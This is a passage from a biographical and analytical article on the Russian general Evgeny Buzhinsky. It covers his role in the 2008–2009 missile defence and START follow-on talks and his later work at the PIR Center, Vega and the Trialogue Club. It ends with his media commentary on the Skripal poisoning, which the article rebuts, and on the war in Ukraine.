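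Decoys are also the best argument for Buzhinsky's claim that the system would not stop Iranian missiles. Lewis and Postol (2008) argued in *The European missile defense folly* that lightweight balloons and low-powered jammers would defeat the American system, and Dvorkin and his colleagues thought it would probably fail against Iran for the same reason. But Russia had far more experience with decoys than Iran did, so a system that could not stop Iranian warheads would do even worse against Russian ones. Buzhinsky was therefore wrong to suggest that the system would work better against Russia, though he was probably right that its interceptors could reach Russian missiles and may have been right that they would not stop Iranian ones.

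No existing test results could settle the matter. The two-stage interceptor had never flown. The three-stage American version hit a mock warhead on 5 December 2008, ten days before the Moscow talks, but the target failed to release its decoys, according to Boese's *Test Hit, Diplomatic Flop for U.S. Missile Defense*. By then, the American system had hit its target in eight of thirteen attempts since 1999.

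Buzhinsky made a better argument in passing, that Russia could not rely on promises that the sites would stay as they were. Lewis and Postol showed how much the radar could be expanded. Its antenna was to have about 20,000 transmitting and receiving modules, on a surface with space for more than 300,000. Filling that space would multiply both the antenna's effective area and its power by about 17, so the radar could handle nearly 300 times as many targets (17 × 17 = 289). This would require rebuilding almost the whole antenna, which Russia would notice well in advance. Dvorkin and his colleagues advised Moscow to concentrate on the system's future expansion and to stop pretending that the first ten interceptors were a threat.

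### The meeting with Representative Tauscher

On 16 December Buzhinsky met four members of the US House of Representatives, led by Ellen Tauscher, a California Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on strategic forces. The following June she became the State Department's senior arms control official. U.S. Embassy Moscow's *General Buzhinskiy Meets Codel Tauscher* (2008), cable 3776 of 31 December, is the fullest account of Buzhinsky speaking for himself, without a diplomat leading the delegation. It places the Rood talks "earlier that day", but the other embassy cable and Boese both date them to 15 December.

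Buzhinsky was more constructive than he had been with Rood. He said Russia and the United States could build a joint defence against short- and medium-range missiles, using the American Aegis and PAC-3 systems, the Russian S-400 and the radar at Qabala. Rood had proposed something similar in Paris. Buzhinsky would accept a joint defence only if Washington gave up its plan for a long-range system in Poland and the Czech Republic.

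NATO and Russia had already been working on shorter-range defences. The NATO-Russia Council, set up in 2002, formed a working group on theatre missile defence, which protects troops in the field (National Academies, *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability*, 2021). Buzhinsky probably had some contact with this work, given his posts, but the cables on his missile defence meetings do not mention any. His proposal to Tauscher covered much the same kinds of weapon. In June 2009 NATO governments told American officials that the Council was the right place to discuss missile defence in Europe (U.S. Mission to NATO, 2009, cable 289).

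Buzhinsky told the visitors that too little trust was left for real cooperation, and he blamed a "slippery slope" of American statements. He said senior officials had told him in 2005 that the United States would not put missile defences outside its own territory. Later they said it would not do so without consulting Russia, and in the end they only informed Russia of the decision. The day before, he had mentioned to Rood only the promise to consult, which he dated to three years earlier. The cables contain no American confirmation of either promise. The Arms Control Association reports that Washington was discussing missile defence cooperation with Poland and the Czech Republic as early as 2004, so any official who gave the first assurance in 2005 was either badly informed or misleading him.

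Buzhinsky said that Iran's missiles could fly about 2,500 kilometres and that Russia did not expect Iran to seek longer ranges soon. Iran launched its first satellite seven weeks later, which showed progress with large rockets. American analysts had said in 2007 that Iran could test an intercontinental missile by 2015 if it decided to build one, but it had not tested one by then.

He also said that the treaty replacing START I should count all warheads and keep START I's requirement to destroy delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers). Russia, he said, did not need another "purely symbolic" document like the Moscow Treaty. "All warheads" probably meant every warhead mounted on a long-range missile, conventional or nuclear. Ryabkov had just told Rood that Russia did not insist on counting weapons in storage. In written comments of 1 June 2009, Russia criticised the Americans for leaving out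 non-nuclear warheads, calling this "double-entry bookkeeping", according to U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-I)* (2009), cable 413.

### The START follow-on talks

Formal negotiations opened in Moscow on 19 and 20 May 2009, led by Anatoly Antonov of the Foreign Ministry and Rose Gottemoeller of the State Department. Buzhinsky was one of eight Defence Ministry officials in a Russian delegation of more than thirty. U.S. Embassy Moscow's *START Follow-On Discussions, Second Session, Moscow, May 20, 2009* (2009), cable 1347 of 26 May, attributes no remark to him. Antonov did almost all the talking for Russia. He wanted the treaty to recognise a link between offensive weapons and missile defence, and argued that it should treat every warhead on a strategic missile as nuclear, because nobody can tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one after launch. In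 its opening statement, Russia also asked for a ban on basing strategic weapons abroad, which Buzhinsky had called for at his briefing in July 2007.

Jeffrey Lewis's *START Follow On Sessions* (2009) lists three more rounds in Geneva by the end of July. U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-II)* (2009), cable 511, names twelve Russians at the session of 22 June. Buzhinsky is not among them, but an Ilin is, apparently the colonel from his directorate. The U.S. State Department's *June 3 U.S.-Russia CFE Meeting* (2009), cable 59424, records that he and Yuri Zaytsev represented the Defence Ministry at talks on the CFE Treaty in Geneva on 3 June, the last day of the second START round. By October other generals were attending the working groups. Buzhinsky's biographies do not give the month of his retirement that year, so he may already have left by the summer.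 He probably had no part in the detailed bargaining that produced New START.

### The end of the third site and the fate of New START

President Barack Obama cancelled the third site on 17 September 2009 and announced a different system for Europe, built around smaller interceptors. Lewis and Postol (2010), in *Flawed and Dangerous U.S. Missile Defense Plan*, welcomed the cancellation because it removed a technically flawed system and averted a confrontation with Russia. Buzhinsky had told Tauscher he hoped Obama would find a solution, but the cables contain no evidence that his arguments influenced the decision.

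The dispute continued after the planned site was cancelled. By late 2011 NATO and Russia had still not agreed on a joint system, and Medvedev was again threatening to deploy Iskanders, according to Riedy's *Missile Defense* (2011). The next year Putin made further nuclear cuts conditional on settling Russia's complaints about American missile defences, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia*. Poland eventually hosted the smaller type of American interceptor at a base that entered service in 2024.

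Obama and Medvedev signed the New START treaty in Prague in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (Golts 2013) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia had proposed limits of 1,675 and 500 in June 2009. The treaty met several demands that Buzhinsky had voiced, though these were government positions and Antonov's team won the concessions. It counted conventional warheads on long-range missiles together with nuclear ones, set rules for eliminating delivery vehicles, brought back inspections and barred both countries from basing strategic weapons abroad. Russia got little on missile defence beyond a sentence in the preamble acknowledging its link with offensive arms.

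New START took effect in February 2011, and in 2021 Russia and the United States used the single five-year extension it allowed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

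## The PIR Center and other work since 2009

When Buzhinsky left the army in 2009, he became a consultant at the PIR Center, a think tank, and deputy chief executive of the Vega Radio Engineering Corporation, a state-controlled company that makes military radar. He left Vega in 2018 but stayed with the PIR Center, whose website is the main source for his later career. The site is good evidence of his titles and the meetings he attended, but it contains much less about what he argued at them.

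### The PIR Center and its ties to the state

Vladimir Orlov, a specialist in international security, founded the PIR Center in April 1994. The initials come from its Russian name, usually translated as Center for Policy Studies in Russia, and also spell the Russian word for "feast". On Think Tanks, a website that catalogues policy institutes, lists it as an independent non-profit organisation that does research, teaching, publishing and consulting. Its first journal, *Yaderny Kontrol* ("Nuclear Control"), appeared in January 1995. The center has about twenty people on its staff list, but counts more than a hundred when it includes advisers, outside authors and lecturers.

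The PIR Center also has close ties to the government. Orlov held a post at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy while he was director, and the Executive Board includes a manager from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, and a researcher at the academy of the Strategic Missile Forces. The Board's secretary left in October 2025 for a job at the Russian embassy in Washington. In a statement that the PIR Center (2019) published for its 25th anniversary, the Board called the organisation a "valuable tool of Russian public diplomacy", a term for efforts to influence opinion abroad.

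The PIR Center displays anniversary greetings from ministers in an online museum. In 2019 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov addressed his letter to the center's director, while Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu addressed his to Buzhinsky. These ties do not prove that the ministries control what the center publishes, but they mean that Buzhinsky remained closer to the Defence Ministry after his move than the word "nongovernmental" suggests.

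### The chairman and the founding director

Buzhinsky chairs the Executive Board, which the PIR Center describes as its highest authority. The board elects the director, approves the annual report, accounts and budget, and appoints an auditor. The director runs the organisation and proposes its programme. Orlov has held that job for most of the center's history.

Orlov stepped down as director in April 2015 but remained on the Board, according to the World Economic Forum's *Vladimir Orlov*. His successor, Albert Zulkharneev, had started at the center as an intern. The Board brought Orlov back as director in November 2019. Buzhinsky has been chairman since 2014, so he has worked with both directors.

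In December 2024 the Board unanimously gave Orlov another five years, on Buzhinsky's initiative, according to the PIR Center (2024). It also adopted Orlov's plan for reorganising the center. On his Telegram channel, Orlov thanked Buzhinsky for ten years as chairman.

Buzhinsky formally leads the body that can replace the director, but the Board looks more like a group of supportive colleagues than a check on Orlov, who is one of its members. The same ten people attended the meetings of 2024 and 2025, and the center reported the main decisions at both as unanimous. The timing of the budget approvals also suggests light supervision. The Board approved the financial plan for 2024 at the meeting announced that December, and the plan for 2025 on 13 October 2025, according to the PIR Center (2025). Most of each year's money had presumably been spent by then, though the Board may have authorised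 the spending earlier in some other way.

### From consultant to chairman

Buzhinsky started at the PIR Center as a consultant and later became senior vice-president, but the center's biographies do not give the date of his promotion. They also differ on when he left these staff posts. The center's note for his 70th birthday gives 2015, while its later profile, *Buzhinskiy, Evgeny P*, gives 2017.

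Both versions say he became chairman in 2014, so for a time he held a senior post in the organisation while chairing the Board that oversaw its director. That overlap lasted about a year if the earlier date is right and about three years if the later one is. The online museum already calls him chairman in its caption to a photograph of him at a meeting between Vladimir Putin and security experts in Sarov, which it dates to 2011. The caption probably uses the title he held when the museum's staff wrote it.

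He was still chairman in July 2026, according to PIR Center's *The 130th Session of the Trialogue Club International* (2026). No headline in PIR Center's *PIR Press News* from the start of October to 13 November 2026 announces a successor.

### The Trialogue Club

Buzhinsky is also co-chair of the Trialogue Club International, a fee-charging discussion club that the center runs for diplomats, business people, journalists and researchers. The club began in 1993, a year before the center, under the name of the newspaper *Moscow News*. Orlov is its president, and the other co-chair is Elena Chernenko, a correspondent for the business daily *Kommersant*, according to a club brochure.

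The co-chairs' public role is to moderate events. In spring 2026, according to PIR Center's *The spring session of the Trialogue Club International* (2026), Buzhinsky chaired the discussion after Sergei Ryabkov, still a deputy foreign minister, spoke on the future of arms control. New START had expired that February, leaving no treaty limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Buzhinsky had negotiated alongside Ryabkov seventeen years earlier, in the missile defence talks with John Rood.

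He moderated again on 8 July 2026, at a meeting in Zvenigorod, outside Moscow, on Russia's foreign policy and the strategic military situation. The ambassadors of Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland attended. The club met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule helps officials speak freely, and it is also why so many of Buzhinsky's appearances are documented by a date and a photograph, without his views.

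### Teaching

Buzhinsky has lectured since 2010 at the PIR Center's International School on Global Security, a residential course for young specialists. In 2013 he began teaching in a module on weapons of mass destruction offered jointly with MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university. He later led the arms control lectures in a dual-degree master's programme on nonproliferation. In 2025 the center also listed him as a lecturer in the international security master's programme it runs with MGIMO.

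He has worked at Lomonosov Moscow State University since 2016. He is an associate professor in its School of World Politics and heads the school's Center for Applied Political-Military Research. He is also a professor at the Institute for Advanced Strategic Studies of the Higher School of Economics, another Moscow university. He probably joined it after April 2020, since the birthday note from that month does not mention it. The PIR Center listed both university posts as current in April 2026.

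### Vega and the Russian International Affairs Council

Vega develops radar and reconnaissance equipment, mainly for aircraft. Its best-known product is the radar on the A-50, the Soviet-designed plane that Russia uses to detect aircraft and direct its own fighters. None of Buzhinsky's biographies explains what he did at Vega. His experience of negotiating with foreign governments would have been useful to a company that exports, but he could equally have handled its relations with the Defence Ministry.

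For nine years Buzhinsky spoke and wrote about missile defence and military balances while he was an executive of Vega, a Russian arms company. Readers abroad could easily have missed this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced him as senior vice-president of the PIR Center, a post he held only during his Vega years, without mentioning the company. The PIR Center's note for his 70th birthday doesn't mention it either. There is no evidence that Vega influenced what he said, and his main positions date from his military service. But a radar manufacturer has an obvious interest in defence spending, and his audience should have known he worked for one.

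He is also a vice-president of the Russian International Affairs Council, which President Dmitry Medvedev set up in 2010 to connect officials with academics and business. He held the position by April 2020, and the PIR Center still listed it in April 2026. The council's president, Dmitry Trenin, sits on the PIR Center's Board, which Buzhinsky chairs.

### Meetings with foreign experts

Much of Buzhinsky's work since 2009 has been in Track 1.5 meetings, which bring together serving officials and outside experts. Officials can test ideas there without committing their governments. A retired general who has negotiated treaties is well suited to these meetings because he knows the official position and no longer has to defend it formally.

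He was in the Russian delegation at a Track 1.5 meeting in Glion, Switzerland, from 10 to 12 March 2014. Russian troops had already taken control of Crimea, and the referendum that Moscow used to justify annexing it followed on 16 March. A PIR Center photograph shows him at the meeting, but its caption does not name the other delegations or the agenda.

A photograph shows Buzhinsky at a Russian-Chinese briefing on missile defence on 26 April 2017, but not whether he spoke. The briefing was part of the Moscow Conference on International Security, which the Russian Defence Ministry organises. That spring the United States had begun to install THAAD, a system for shooting down shorter-range missiles, in South Korea. China and Russia both objected, and China was especially worried about the system's radar. The dispute resembled the one over the Czech radar ten years earlier, which Buzhinsky knew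 at first hand. In both disputes, the United States cited the threat from a smaller country's missiles, while a nuclear power suspected that it was the real target.

The third dated example is a seminar that the PIR Center held with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, on 10 and 11 December 2019. The treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles had ended that August, and New START would expire in little more than a year unless the two governments extended it. The seminar took place less than a month after Orlov announced that the PIR Center would hold fewer "crowded conferences" and more small Track 1.5 meetings, so its organisers had probably planned it before his announcement.

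No evidence links the seminar to the later extension of New START. This kind of gap makes Track 1.5 meetings hard to evaluate. Their defenders can point to ideas that later appeared in official talks, but without minutes nobody can tell whether the experts proposed them or heard them from the officials.

The center's photographs of Buzhinsky since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 all show events in Russia. These events include an October 2022 seminar at MGIMO on reducing nuclear risks and the June 2024 launch of the center's *Security Index Yearbook*, on whose editorial board he sits. Some contact with Americans has continued. According to PIR Center's *The summer session of the Trialogue Club International* (2025), Thomas Graham of the Council on Foreign Relations in New York joined a Trialogue Club round table on US-Russian relations by video, and Buzhinsky took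 part as co-chair.

### Articles and lectures

The PIR Center highlights four articles that Buzhinsky wrote for its periodicals. Two appeared in 2013 in its journal, *Security Index*, and the others in 2015 and 2016 in *Russia Confidential*, a monthly bulletin. The center lists them by issue number, without titles or summaries, so his June 2007 article in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* is a better guide to how he argues in print, though he wrote it as a serving official defending government policy.

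The title of a lecture he gave on 6 June 2023 gives some indication of his later outlook. In the PIR Center's record, it begins "The Long Twilight of the Arms Control Regime" and also mentions the danger of a new arms race and a "regional factor". Russia had suspended its participation in New START less than four months before. "Long twilight" implies a gradual decline in which the suspension was only one step. The "regional factor" presumably meant that arms races could start between countries other than Russia and the United States, a concern consistent with his 2007 proposal to open the intermediate-range missile treaty to more members.

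The PIR Center has worked on new military technologies since at least 2016, as its *PIR-25* describes, but it does not list autonomous weapons or military artificial intelligence among Buzhinsky's specialisms. Its usual speaker on new military technologies is Vadim Kozyulin, his colleague on the Board. At a seminar in April 2026, Kozyulin argued that a ban on lethal autonomous systems was impossible and that humans alone were responsible for the deaths such weapons caused, according to the PIR Center (2026).

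### The Skripal poisoning

The public knows Buzhinsky better as a broadcaster than as an author. Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel general on the center's advisory board, credited him in 2025 with the "popularity of a prominent military expert", won on political programmes on Russian television. Most of these programmes are studio debates on state-controlled channels, and they reach a much larger audience than any arms control journal.

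He has also appeared in the British media. In the web address of an item about him, Channel 4 attributes to him the claim that Britain staged the Skripal poisoning. The accompanying text describes him as a former Defence Ministry official and chairman of a Moscow think tank, but does not include his reasons or exact words.

Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia fell seriously ill in Salisbury, in southern England, on 4 March 2018. *Salisbury Poisoning Suspect Named As Russian Colonel* reports that British officials said the poison was Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed the Russian government. Russia denied any involvement. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to them, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

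The staging theory was circulating in Russian state media within days. On 13 March a writer for the news agency Sputnik called it "much more plausible" that the British authorities had arranged the attack to "further demonize Russia", according to *Skripal Poisoning* by DFRLab, an American research group that tracks disinformation. The claim that Channel 4 attributes to Buzhinsky matches this theory.

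Britain did not stage the poisoning, and the evidence against that theory is strong. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban, confirmed Britain's identification of the poison in April 2018, though it did not say who had made it. On 5 September the British authorities named two Russian suspects and released their photographs. They said the men were thought to work for Russian military intelligence, as DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* describes. The investigative group Bellingcat then linked both men to that service independently of the police. A public inquiry into Sturgess's death, chaired by the former Supreme Court judge Lord Hughes, found in December 2025 that Russian military intelligence officers had carried out the attack and that Putin must have authorised it.

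### The war in Ukraine

Buzhinsky commented on Ukraine well before the full-scale invasion. During the earlier fighting in the Donbas, the Kyiv Post reprinted his Vox interview under a headline in which he said that Russia would defend eastern Ukraine. Russia was by then backing armed separatists there while denying that its own forces were fighting.

The best indication of Buzhinsky's public role since 2022 is a 75th-birthday greeting from Vasily Lata, a fellow member of the Board. Lata praised him for trying to "objectively assess" the course of the "special military operation", the Russian government's name for the invasion, and for contributing to "achieving Victory". These aims can conflict, because an analyst who is trying to help one side win has a reason to leave out bad news. Lata was complimenting a friend and did not quote any of Buzhinsky's assessments. The greeting is evidence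 that Buzhinsky's colleagues regard him as a supporter of the war effort, but not of how accurate his commentary has been or whether he has criticised the way the army has fought.
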